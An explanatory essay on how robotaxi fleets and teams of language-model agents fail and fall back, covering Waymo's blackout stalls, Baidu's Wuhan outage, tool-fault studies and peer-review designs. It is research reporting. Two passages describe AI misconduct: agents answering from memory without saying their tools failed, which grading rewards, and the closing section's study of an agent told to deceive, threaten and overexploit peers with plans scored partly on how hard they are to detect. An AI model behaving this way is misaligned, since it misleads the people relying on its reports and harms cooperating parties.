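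Robotaxis can also block each other, as Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout. He pointed out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard for a company that treats each car as a separate problem. He also suspected that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Waymo confirmed a backlog, but its account doesn't show whether poor sorting made it worse.

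The number of staff may not have been the whole problem. The 7,000 crossings between noon and 11 p.m. average about 11 a minute. If each had needed a two-minute confirmation, about 21 assistants would have been busy on average, less than a third of the 70 or so that Waymo reported in March. So either the requests came in a sharp peak, as Waymo maintains, or they took much longer than two minutes, or most of the assistants were busy with something else. This estimate leaves out any requests from cars caught in ordinary gridlock.

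### One cause, hundreds of requests

A company can run a large fleet with a small staff because cars usually need help for unrelated reasons, which keeps the total number of requests fairly steady. If 800 cars each needed help once every 200 minutes, the staff would get an average of 40 requests every ten minutes. They would get more than 60 in only about one ten-minute period in 800, so planning for 60 would seem prudent.

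This reasoning fails in a power cut because every car has the same problem at once. If each car now needs help three times as often, the average rises to 120 requests in ten minutes, which the operator could not have predicted from the old statistics. Identical software makes the surge worse, since cars with the same threshold for asking tend to ask in the same situations. This is a common-cause failure even though no car broke down. The traffic signals failed, and the cars' shared response overloaded the people who were supposed to help.

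Emergency services also had trouble reaching Waymo by phone. San Francisco's emergency management department called the company's first responder hotline 31 times during the blackout, and one 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes the mayor texting the locations of blocked streets to Waymo's chief executive, sending five messages in three hours.

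At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. SFCTA reports that they delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. At a state regulator's conference in January, a Waymo representative spoke of a "small number of instances" of obstruction, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The three known cars are consistent with that description, but the city can't be sure there were no others. SFMTA, the city's transportation agency, told the regulator that San Francisco's records can't fully show how the cars affected emergency response.

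### Should Waymo have paused sooner?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, called the blackout an "operational management failure" in an interview with Fortune. He saw no sign that the cars' software had failed. The company couldn't help so many cars at once, and he thought it should have suspended service as soon as they began having problems. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

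Waymo first said that the power failure had been significant, that it was committed to making its technology adjust to traffic in such events, and that it had coordinated closely with city officials throughout. By March its position on coordination had changed. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told the supervisors that Waymo took full responsibility for the "communication gaps" that evening. He said it hadn't paused at once because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations safely.

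That is a good reason not to cancel a trip halfway, especially in a dark city, but a weaker reason to accept new trips, since Waymo could have stopped taking bookings and still let passengers on board finish their rides. In the illustrative queue, pausing bookings after ten minutes would have left 20 cars waiting, instead of 120 after an hour. Koopman is probably right about the timing, but he judged it with hindsight, and the utility had given Waymo a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

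However, pausing doesn't remove the cars from the road. An empty car heading for its depot still has to cross dark signals, and if several hundred set off together, they could cause the jam the pause was meant to prevent. It is therefore sensible for the cars to park first and return in waves.

### The case for stopping

It makes sense for a single car to stop when its software is uncertain. If the car misreads a dark intersection and drives on, it may hit someone at speed, whereas waiting at the line mostly delays other people. Waymo reports that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco, and that the 7,000 crossings passed without incident.

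Even with no incidents in 7,000 crossings, the true rate could be as high as one in about 2,300, at the usual 95% confidence level. Waymo hasn't published how often its remote staff told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone, so nobody outside the company can judge how many mistakes the confirmations prevented.

The argument for stopping weakens as more cars do it. On a street with two lanes in each direction, drivers can get around one stopped car, but a second one beside it blocks that side of the street for buses, ambulances and other robotaxis. One San Francisco resident counted five Waymos crowding the intersection outside his apartment, and his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up. For a related reason, Dresner and Stone had the cars inside their simulated intersection keep moving.

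So the right default depends partly on how many other cars have already stopped. A single car doesn't have that information, but the company running the fleet does. The company could set a limit on how many cars wait for advice. Beyond that limit, cars would stop requesting advice and drive to the nearest legal parking space they can reach without crossing an intersection where the traffic lights are out. Waymo's order to pull over had roughly this effect, but people had to decide to give it, and by then the cars had been stalling for some time.

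### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main technical change was a software update that gives the cars information about regional power outages, so that they can cross dark signals more decisively and send fewer requests. In the illustrative queue, cutting requests from 12 to 6 a minute would eliminate the backlog without new hires, and the benefit would grow with the fleet.

The company also told the supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and introduced a form of triage. Triage could matter a great deal because if staff answer requests in the order they arrive, a car blocking an ambulance waits as long as one on an empty corner.

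Some of this is hard to check, because Cooper couldn't give the number of additional staff. He also wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into Waymo's software, as both the fire and emergency management departments had recommended. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected that some of the remote assistants work in the Philippines; the others are in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo answered that their location had made no difference. Remote help also depends on a network, which is a more serious problem. Smith notes that if the power cut had also brought down all wireless communication, no number of assistants could have helped.

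### The evening the cars stopped in Wuhan

Baidu, a Chinese technology company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Neither a widespread power cut nor a problem with the traffic signals explained the stoppage.

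FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), a Chinese report on the service's later return, includes one passenger's account. The car juddered as it set off, turned a corner and stopped. A message on the screen reported a fault in the driving system, told the passenger to stay inside with the seat belt on, and said staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, and the passenger pressed the emergency button. An agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The door opened normally, and the passenger left.

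Other passengers found it harder to leave. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) quotes a traffic officer who said the doors worked, but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Caixin Global's summary mentions people stranded on an expressway and minor collisions. A car stopped in a fast lane is not in a safe state if other vehicles can hit it and its passengers are afraid to get out.

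The claims about that evening come from sources of very different weight.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Numerous cars stopped in the middle of roads and could not move | Wuhan police, in an official statement |
| Nobody was injured | Wuhan police |
| The cause was a "system failure", with an investigation still under way | Wuhan police, as a preliminary finding |
| At least 100 cars stopped | A traffic police officer, in a video from a news outlet |
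| Some passengers spent nearly two hours inside | Local media |
| The cause was a network fault | A customer service agent, as one passenger recalled |
| A safety self-check stopped the cars deliberately | An unnamed industry insider, in the Chinese press |

FintecDaily also refers to a large-scale cloud fault, a failure in the central computers that the cars connect to, but acknowledges in the same article that Baidu hasn't disclosed the cause. A cloud fault is therefore a plausible guess. It would explain why so many cars stopped together, but so would a bad software update or a mobile network failure.

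The number of stopped cars isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Caixin Global puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 in late 2024. If it was still about that size, 100 stopped cars would be around a tenth of it. A complete failure of a system that every car needs should have stopped all the cars in service, while a partial failure might have stopped only some. But 100 is a minimum, and nobody has published how many cars were in service at the time.

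Engineers elsewhere can't learn much from Wuhan about choosing a default until they know what failed. If the cars lost their connection but their sensors and brakes still worked, they could in principle have driven to the side of the road, and stopping in the lane was a poor choice by their designers. If the fault disabled the driving software itself, an immediate stop may have been the only option.

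### The permit freeze in China

Baidu's customer service confirmed the next day that it had suspended all Apollo Go rides in Wuhan. In April, China stopped issuing new level 4 licenses, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Companies could keep running their existing cars but couldn't add robotaxis, start new test projects or expand to another city.

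Three agencies, including the industry ministry, also met officials from the cities that host such vehicles and told local governments to conduct a full self-review and strengthen safety monitoring to prevent similar incidents. The report mentions no specific rule about where a car must stop or how quickly a company must remove it.

*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported on July 23 that the freeze had ended that month. In August, people in some outer districts of Wuhan could book Apollo Go cars again. Riders in the city's economic development zone completed trips, while those in the Caidian district could place an order but often waited a long time without getting a car. The reopened areas did not include the crowded center, where a stopped car does the most damage.

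A Wuhan transport official had promised on April 2 that the investigation's findings would be made public. FintecDaily reported that, as of September 5, Baidu had not disclosed the specific cause or the details of its repairs. The service therefore resumed before the public could check whether the fault was fixed.

Baidu changed what it tells riders. A risk notice from August 18 lists network faults, lost communication, hacking and power failures as known risks, which riders accept by placing an order. The notice may help the company in a dispute with a passenger, but it doesn't help a driver stuck behind a stopped car. A draft revision of the road safety law, which had its first reading a week later, on August 25, would instead penalize the manufacturer or importer for traffic violations committed while the automated system is driving. A company that attributes a violation to something else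 would have to prove it.

### Who can make the rules in California

San Francisco had no comparable power over Waymo, because the state regulates robotaxis. As of May 2026, the United States also had no federal safety law for automated vehicles (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). A bill to create one, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, was still a draft.

California had already passed a law in 2024, AB 1777, that requires companies to have a telephone line from July 1, 2026, on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. The hold in December lasted 53 minutes. The law also provides for emergency geofencing, in which first responders tell robotaxis to keep out of an area.

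The city's transportation agency, SFMTA, also asked the state to have companies consult local agencies on their emergency plans, test those plans in joint exercises, and update them as fleets and service areas grow. It wanted companies to disclose the number, length and location of stoppages on request, because Waymo had refused in January to say how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret. A judge reprimanded the company for refusing.

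Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued that the blackout showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A rule on waiting times would suit the problem better than a fixed ratio of staff to cars, because one assistant for 43 cars may be enough when requests are rare but far too few when all the cars need help at once.

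The city's request that a company's duties grow with its fleet also makes sense. A company that doubles both its fleet and its remote staff keeps the same ratio of staff to cars, but twice as many cars stop on the same streets when something affects them all.

### July 4 and the November floods

Waymo's cars have caused trouble in San Francisco at least twice since the blackout. On July 4, 2026, crowds watched fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed to traffic. Dozens of Waymos then got stuck in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo acknowledged only that congestion had disrupted "several" vehicles. Some were stuck so long that their batteries ran out and they had to be towed, so waiting is a safe fallback for an electric car only while it has charge.

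Many people in the area also lost phone service. Koopman pointed out that a robotaxi without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen assistants couldn't free 100 cars at once even if every connection worked. He had made much the same criticism in December.

Mayor Lurie wrote to the state that the cars had "become immobilized in travel lanes" by the end of the show and brought traffic to a standstill. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the mayor wanted companies to "prove it before you deploy it". Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup games and the Super Bowl. Many human drivers were stuck in the same jam, so the cars didn't cause all of it. Uber had also blamed Waymo in a letter to the city two days before the mayor's, but Uber competes with Waymo for riders.

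The second case was a flood on November 18. At about 10:20 a.m., a Waymo stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes still usable. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) also quotes a rider who had spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times. The rider could no longer reach support and guessed that too many others were calling.

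Waymo paused its service at about 11 a.m. It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, a page from a public register of robot incidents. That was better than in December, but the rider's trip had begun at around 8:50, so at least one car had been having trouble for up to two hours before the pause. On November 23, Waymo acted earlier, suspending service across the Bay Area at 4 a.m., ahead of forecast storms and high tides, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports.

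Waymo has therefore become quicker to take its cars off the road. There is much less evidence that cars already driving have a better fallback when they meet a situation they can't handle. In July and November, cars again stopped in lanes that other people needed. Neither event tests the update for power outages, because dark traffic signals didn't cause either one, and Waymo hasn't published the counts needed to compare them fairly with the 1,593 stops in December.

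Making the cars less likely to stop isn't an obvious solution, because some of Waymo's failures involved cars that kept going. Earlier in 2026, a software fault had led Waymos in San Antonio, Texas, to drive into deeply flooded streets, so the car that stopped short of the water on Oak Street had avoided the more dangerous mistake. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways the day before the Oak Street flood, citing an "imminent hazard". Three of its cars had entered an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were forming a blockade. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

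Pausing the whole service avoids both kinds of mistake, and it is the easiest fallback to carry out when a forecast gives a day's notice, but earthquakes come without warning. Pausing also removes transport when some people may need it to evacuate. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have urged planners to prepare for emergencies in cities where many people depend on automated vehicles. San Francisco can manage without Waymo for a few stormy days because it still has taxis with human drivers, but that gets harder as more residents rely on the service.

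## Teams of language-model agents when a peer or tool fails

A software agent that stops partway through a task may, for example, have paid a supplier without placing the order, and its peers then have to work out which steps it completed. It usually doesn't block anything, though, whereas a robotaxi that stops can block a street.

In one common arrangement, an orchestrator splits a job among specialized agents. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an HR agent processing a new hire has to coordinate with an IT agent that sets up accounts and a finance agent that sets up payroll.

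*EffGen* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes software that decides whether a request needs a team of agents before any work starts. It scores the request from 0 to 10 on its length, the number of separate requirements, the subjects and tools involved, and the depth of reasoning needed. The software gives a low-scoring request to a single agent and splits a high-scoring one into subtasks, running independent subtasks in parallel and dependent ones in sequence.

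The way a job is split among agents affects how much damage a failure does. If five agents work in sequence and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 77% of the time. If they work in parallel and one fails, the orchestrator still has most of the results and has to decide whether they are enough. A wrong result can do more damage than a missing one, because later agents build on it.

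### A lost request or a lost reply

Suppose the HR agent asks the finance agent to pay the new employee a $1,000 signing bonus and gets no reply. The HR agent can't tell whether the request was lost before the finance agent received it or the reply was lost after the bonus was paid. As in the two generals problem, no number of confirmations removes this doubt completely. If the HR agent waits, the employee may never get the bonus, but if it asks again, the employee may get $2,000.

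The usual solution is to make requests idempotent, meaning safe to repeat. Reading a file or setting a salary to $5,000 is already safe to repeat, but raising a salary by $500 is not. For a payment, the sender attaches a unique number to the request. The receiver stores that number with the result, and if the same number arrives again, it returns the stored result without paying again. The receiver must record the number and the payment in a single step, because if it crashed between the two, it might not be able to tell whether it had already paid.

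Language models often reword a request before trying again. If the software creates a new number for every call, the reworded request looks like a second bonus. The software should instead assign one number to each step in the job, such as "signing bonus for this employee", and reuse it each time the agent asks for that step.

Repeating a request doesn't help if a later step can't succeed. Suppose the HR agent has created a record and the IT agent has opened accounts, but the finance agent can't set up payroll. The team can then run compensating steps, which undo the finished work in reverse order by closing the accounts and then canceling the record. These steps can fail too, so they need to be safe to repeat. The team should keep a log outside any one agent, so that another agent can finish the cleanup if the one running it crashes.

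Compensation can't undo every step. The team can apologize for a welcome email, but the employee has still read it, so it makes sense to leave irreversible steps until the end.

### How retries multiply

Retries work well against brief, unrelated faults. If 10% of calls fail independently, four attempts will all fail once in 10,000 times. If a tool is down, though, every retry fails and adds to the load on it.

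The extra load multiplies when several layers retry. Suppose an orchestrator calls a finance agent, which calls a payroll tool, which calls a database, and each caller makes up to four attempts, the first plus three retries. If the database is down, the tool tries it four times per request. The agent calls the tool four times, which brings the total to 16 database attempts, and the orchestrator calls the agent four times, which brings it to 64. If only the payroll tool retried, the database would receive four attempts.

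Mismatched timeouts make this worse. If the tool needs 20 seconds for its four attempts but the agent waits only 10, the agent sends a second request while the tool is still working on the first. Each caller can prevent this by passing on how much time is left. Agents can also wait a random time before each retry so they don't all retry at once. Srivastava and colleagues' software includes both measures and circuit breakers.

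A circuit breaker is a small program that stands between a caller and a tool and stops calls to a tool that keeps failing. Its states take their names from electrical circuits, where a closed circuit carries current:

- **Closed.** Calls go through. The breaker counts failures and opens after too many, for example five in a row.
- **Open.** The breaker rejects every call immediately, without contacting the tool, for a set time such as 30 seconds.
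- **Half-open.** When that time is up, the breaker lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens for another 30 seconds.

With these settings, a breaker in front of the database would cut the 64 attempts to five, plus one trial every 30 seconds. While the breaker is open, it should return a message stating that the tool is unavailable and when to try again, because a bare error message may lead a language model to rephrase its request.

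### When the tools stop working

A circuit breaker can count only the failures it detects. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, October 2026) measured how agents respond to a wider range of faults. The researchers put a program between the agents and their tools to corrupt, delay or block the results. The tools used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. To get a realistic mix of faults, the researchers had a language model classify 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public MCP projects.

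| Fault | What the agent receives | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | An error message | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | A result with about a third of its words replaced | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Nothing | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | The wrong type of data, such as a number instead of text | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | The result, 30 seconds late | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | A result with a few small changes | 1.4% |

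A circuit breaker would detect errors and missing replies, and a format check would catch invalid output. But incorrect outputs and minor mistakes, about 15% of the mix, look like normal results.

About 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent. The program chose a fault at the agent's first tool call and, if the fault was permanent, applied it to every later call to any tool. In about two thirds of draws, the agent could expect only error messages for the whole task. Iannillo and colleagues describe this as a stress test, since people are more likely to report persistent faults.

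The agents ran on two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b, in three software frameworks. They attempted 25 tasks, and another language model graded the results from 0 to 10. The average score fell from 8.08 without faults to 3.23 with them.

Agents completed 88 to 97% of runs with faults, depending on the model and framework, compared with 95 to 100% without. But among runs completed both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%. The agents usually fell back on handing in poor work, which turned a visible tool failure into a bad answer that a peer might not notice.

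The study did not find that the larger model handled faults better. With faults, the larger model completed 91.1% of its runs and the smaller model 95.6%, but the larger model also completed slightly fewer without faults. The estimated difference in the share of their normal scores that the two models kept was close to zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 39 percentage points worse for the larger model to 37 points better. That interval is wide given that the average score under faults was only about 40% of normal, so the study can't rule out a large difference in either direction.

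The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is therefore a stronger claim than its evidence supports. Both models are also far less capable than the best ones of late 2026. And when every tool returns an error, a more capable model has few ways to do better besides already knowing the answer or saying clearly that it can't get one.

The choice of framework may matter more. Agents in LangChain lost the least, and those in the other two frameworks lost about 0.8 to 0.9 points more. Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because the agents in each framework also made different numbers of tool calls and so encountered different numbers of faults.

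The agents' reasoning shows that they treated permanent faults as temporary. In a car-pricing task, one agent noted that all three of its tools had denied access and that it could stop, but it also wrote "maybe still can try?" and continued until it ran out of turns.

### When an honest answer scores zero

In a map task, one agent reported that it couldn't use the search tool and offered to try another approach. It scored 0.0 on every measure. In a unit-conversion task, another agent did all the conversions from memory instead of calling its tools. It scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools.

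The second answer may have been correct, since a model can know how many meters are in a mile. But answering from memory is dangerous with live prices or bank balances, and the user gets no sign that the agent never checked. Runs with very poor tool use earned 16% of all the credit for fulfilling tasks when there were faults, compared with 5% when there were none.

Iannillo and colleagues point out that such grading gives the same low score to an agent that recognizes a tool has failed and one that fails to use a working tool. A developer who chooses or trains agents by these scores will favor agents that guess. Guessing is a particularly bad default in a team, because an orchestrator can send the work elsewhere if it is told "tool unavailable" but will pass on a plausible guess. It would be better to grade separately whether the agent recognized the fault, whether it reported it, and how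 useful the rest of its answer was.

### Peers that review each other's work

Teams can catch some bad answers by having agents check one another. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) presents a design for this that has no orchestrator. Each agent does the part of a task that matches its abilities and passes the rest to a neighbor. The design targets gray failures that persist from task to task. One bad answer can ruin the current task, but it isn't enough reason to exclude an agent, because healthy models also make mistakes. MeshHeal therefore works on two timescales.

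The fast process checks each answer before anyone uses it:

1. A healthy neighbor with the same abilities scores the answer three times, from 0 to 1, and the system takes the middle score.
2. If that score is 0.4 or less, or the three scores differ widely, two reviewers score the answer separately. They read each other's explanations and score it again, and the average of their second scores counts.
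3. If the average is 0.4 or less, the reviewers write corrections, and an agent combines them into a replacement.

Scores "differ widely" when their standard deviation is at least 0.55, close to the maximum possible for three scores between 0 and 1. Disagreement alone therefore brings in a second reviewer only when one score is near 0 and the other two are near 1.

The slow process looks for a pattern across tasks. It measures how far each of an agent's scores falls below the recent average of healthy neighbors doing the same kind of work, then averages the last eight shortfalls. It subtracts the typical value for healthy neighbors from this average and divides the difference by their normal spread, or by 0.10 if the spread is smaller. If the result is 1.2 or more, the agent becomes "watched", and two reviewers check everything it produces. If two results in a row are 2 or more, the agent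 is isolated and gets no ordinary work.

In an audit, healthy agents' answers scored 0.89 on average and degraded agents' answers 0.08, a shortfall of 0.81. Suppose an agent has kept up with its neighbors on one kind of task, and the system divides its average shortfall by the minimum of 0.10. The agent's first bad answer raises the average shortfall to 0.81/8, or about 0.10, which gives a result of 1.0. The second bad answer raises the result to just over 2, and the system marks the agent as watched. The third raises it to about 3, and the system isolates the agent. By then, the fast process has had a chance to replace all three answers.

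After every ten tasks, an isolated agent becomes eligible for a test on real work, which two reviewers check. If its result drops below 2, the agent returns to "watched" status, and a later result below 1.2 returns it to normal. In one experiment, isolating a degraded agent took 8 to 12 tasks on average, and bringing it back after it recovered took about 45 tasks.

The main experiment used six agents. After a healthy phase, the researchers switched two of them from gpt-oss-120b to a model with 1 billion parameters. The table compares MeshHeal with other ways of organizing the same agents. Token counts, which measure the text a model reads and writes, indicate cost.

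| Method | Accuracy, all healthy | Accuracy, two degraded | Tokens per task, two degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 83.1% | 83.9% | 51,000 |
| Symphony | 82.7% | 80.7% | 115,000 |
| SAC | 82.2% | 74.6% | 178,000 |
| RAPS | 80.0% | 65.3% | 48,000 |
| AgentNet | 72.9% | 55.7% | 43,000 |
| AutoGen | 78.7% | 42.4% | 15,000 |

Symphony, which makes several plans and has agents vote, came closest to matching MeshHeal. In a second experiment, where agents degraded and recovered at different times, MeshHeal's lead over Symphony shrank to 0.6 percentage points (81.2% against 80.6%). The stronger argument for MeshHeal is that it used less than half as many tokens as Symphony.

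AutoGen did so badly because one of the two degraded agents was its manager, which handled every task. In the second experiment, AutoGen's accuracy was 66% when only the other agent was degraded, but 14 to 18% when the manager was degraded. The comparison puts AutoGen at a disadvantage, but it shows how much a gray failure in a coordinator can reduce accuracy.

MeshHeal's main weakness is that it judges agents relative to their peers. If all the agents run on the same model and an update makes that model worse, no agent falls behind the others, so the slow process finds nothing. The experiments never degraded more than a third of the agents. Reviewers who read each other's explanations may also persuade each other to make the same mistake, which Reid and colleagues call conformity bias. Chen and colleagues leave other kinds of failure, which would include peers that lie on purpose, for later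 work.

### A telescope with four levels of control

If no healthy peer is available, an agent can fall back to something simpler. *JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in steps for a solar telescope on the Chinese coast. Three agents watch for clouds, solar flares and poor image quality, and a language model uses their advice to decide what to observe.

| Level | Who or what decides |
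|---|---|
| 0 | A remote language model, using the agents' advice |
| 1 | A language model at the station, using plain data summaries from the agents |
| 2 | The telescope's older rule-based scheduler |
| 3 | A person |

A monitor keeps testing whether the remote model responds. After three failed calls in a row, each with a 5-second timeout, the system drops to level 1 within a minute. One successful call returns it to level 0.

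This works well if the connection is either up or down, but a weak connection could make the system switch back and forth. The table shows how many calls each switch would take on average, assuming calls fail independently. The last column shows the effect of requiring three successes in a row before switching back.

| Share of calls that fail | Calls before dropping to level 1 | Calls before returning, one success | Calls before returning, three in a row |
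|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 155 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 | 14 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 | 155 |

When 80% of calls fail, the system changes level about once every five calls. Requiring three successes in a row would keep it at level 1 for about 155 calls, which is reasonable with such a poor connection. A minimum stay at the lower level would also reduce switching. A simple circuit breaker also closes after one successful trial, but its waiting time limits how often it can switch.

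Rapid switching may do little harm, because the system doesn't need to restart and separate safety checks cover every command at every level. But the two models might assess the same clouds differently, which might keep changing the observing plan. Tong and colleagues report how long a switch takes but don't report any test with an unstable connection.

The more basic problem with Level 1 is that nobody has yet compared the station's model with the remote one. The station still lacks the hardware to run its own model properly. In the planned production version, the telescope will have no outside connection, so this untested model would become the main one. The older scheduler has run for two and a half years, which makes it the better-tested fallback.

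Tong and colleagues say their design ensures that the system never becomes less capable than the old automation, but that seems too strong. The monitor checks whether the model answers but not how good the answers are, and the safety checks reject only commands that break a limit. A command that wastes an hour of clear sky without breaking a limit would pass both.

### An ambulance and a silent language model

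*SIGMA* (Payra, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a much smaller job, so the system can run without it more easily. An operator types an instruction, for example that an ambulance is coming from the north and going south. The model converts it into a list of 16 zeros and ones, one for each possible movement through the intersection. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the lights based on this list, queues and waiting times. If the language model doesn't respond, the list becomes all zeros and the same controller keeps running.

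The researchers simulated this fallback by making the language model fail at random, independently in each run.

| Chance that the model fails | Average emergency vehicle wait | Average wait for all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 s | 77.5 s |
| 10% | 28.4 s | 76.8 s |
| 50% | 47.9 s | 76.2 s |
| 100% | 72.4 s | 74.9 s |

When the model always fails, ordinary traffic is no worse off, but emergency vehicles wait three times as long. The two middle rows add little information about emergency vehicles, because their waits in those rows are almost exactly weighted averages of their waits in the first and last rows.

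Assuming that failures are independent of emergencies ignores the possibility that the model fails when people need it most. A storm or an earthquake can cut network connections and injure people at the same time. If the model is down 10% of the time but half of all emergency trips happen during those hours, the average emergency wait is about 48 seconds, the same as in the 50% row.

The experiments also cover only one intersection at a time. Suppose an ambulance passes eight intersections that all rely on the same language-model service. At the average waits in the table, the ambulance waits about 3 minutes in total when the service works and nearly 10 when it doesn't. If the service is down 10% of the time, one trip in ten has the longer wait. If each intersection instead failed independently at the same rate, at least four of the eight would fail on only about one trip in 200.

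The fallback also hides the failure from the controller, which receives the same list of zeros when there is no emergency. The operator should at least get an alert that the instruction didn't go through. Payra and colleagues note that any method that produces a valid list could replace the language model. A form with two menus, one for where the ambulance is coming from and one for where it is going, would be enough and would keep working without the language model.

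## Language-model agents when a peer defects

An agent that defects may do excellent work for its own benefit, so peers that check only the quality of its answers may find nothing wrong. When they notice that it has broken an arrangement, they have to decide whether to overlook the breach, retaliate or stop working with the agent, often before they know whether it acted on purpose.

### One greedy agent in a shared fishery

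Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, tested what a single defector does to a group of language-model agents. They used GovSim, a simulation in which agents talk and then each decide how much to take from a shared resource. It has three settings: a fishery, a sheep pasture and a pollution problem. Each group had four agents and up to 12 rounds, and the researchers instructed one agent to behave in one of six ways:

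- **Greedy exploitation.** It takes more than its share, often while sounding polite.
- **Strategic deception.** It makes promises that it plans to break.
- **Threat.** It demands a large share and threatens the others if they object.
- **Punishment.** It harms agents that break the rules or compete with it, even at its own expense.
- **First-mover advantage.** It takes so much early on that the others have little choice left.
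- **Panic buying.** It takes too much because it expects the others to do so first.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, planned the defection over many turns:

1. It wrote five plans covering all 12 rounds. For each round, a plan gave a message to send, an amount to take and details such as what would trigger the defection.
2. It rejected plans that broke the simulation's rules or didn't match the intended behavior.
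3. It scored the rest on how well they matched the behavior, how much the agent would gain, how hard the plan was to detect and how persuasive its messages were. The plan with the highest average won.
4. After each round, it revised the rest of the plan to fit what the other agents had said and done.

Planning made the defector much more destructive. Kulshreshtha and colleagues rated groups on a 100-point scale that combines survival, catch, equality and overuse. Groups running on GPT-4.1-mini scored 100 without a defector, about 51 when the defector followed a single unchecked plan, and 16 when it followed the full procedure.

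The table shows how long the resource lasted, averaged over the six behaviors.

| Model | Rounds survived, no defector | Rounds survived, one defector | Runs lasting all 12 rounds, without and with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 100%, 20% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 100%, 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 80%, 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 20%, 0% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 33%, 20% |
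| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0%, 0% |

Cooperative groups were perfectly stable only with the two GPT models, although the paper's summary describes cooperative groups in general that way. Mistral 7B used up the resource in one round with or without a defector. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes that all but a small fraction of models failed to sustain the resource in the original GovSim experiments, mostly because they couldn't reason about long-term consequences. A collapse is therefore weak evidence that any agent defected.

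### What the other three agents did

Kulshreshtha and colleagues measured the group's results but didn't report how the other agents reacted to the defector. On GPT-4.1-mini, 34% of catches exceeded the sustainable amount when one of the four agents defected, compared with none when nobody defected. The defector made only a quarter of all the catches, so some of the other agents must have overfished too. They may have retaliated, panicked, or just kept taking the same amount while the pool shrank.

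An example shows why their reaction matters. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), a GovSim pool holds up to 100 units. Whatever remains after each round doubles, up to that limit, but the pool collapses if it falls below 5. Cooperating agents on the GPT models took an average of 10 units each per round. That leaves 60 units, which would double to 120 but are capped at 100.

Suppose one agent takes 25 units, as in one of the greedy plans, and the others carry on as before. The pool holds 90 units after one round, 70 after two and 30 after three, and the fourth round empties it. The defector gets at most 105 units, less than the 120 it would have collected by cooperating for 12 rounds.

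If the other three cut their catch to 8 units each, the group takes 49 and the pool recovers completely every round. The fishery survives, but the defector is now rewarded with 300 units, while the others collect 96 each.

The group could avoid this choice if it had the power to restrain the defector, but it might not use that power. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents managing a fishery could write their own laws, including fines for excessive catches and the removal of a member. They drafted laws that would have saved the group, then voted them down. Their willingness to sacrifice a member depended on how scarce fish were and on a single sentence in their instructions.

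### How one mistake turns into a feud

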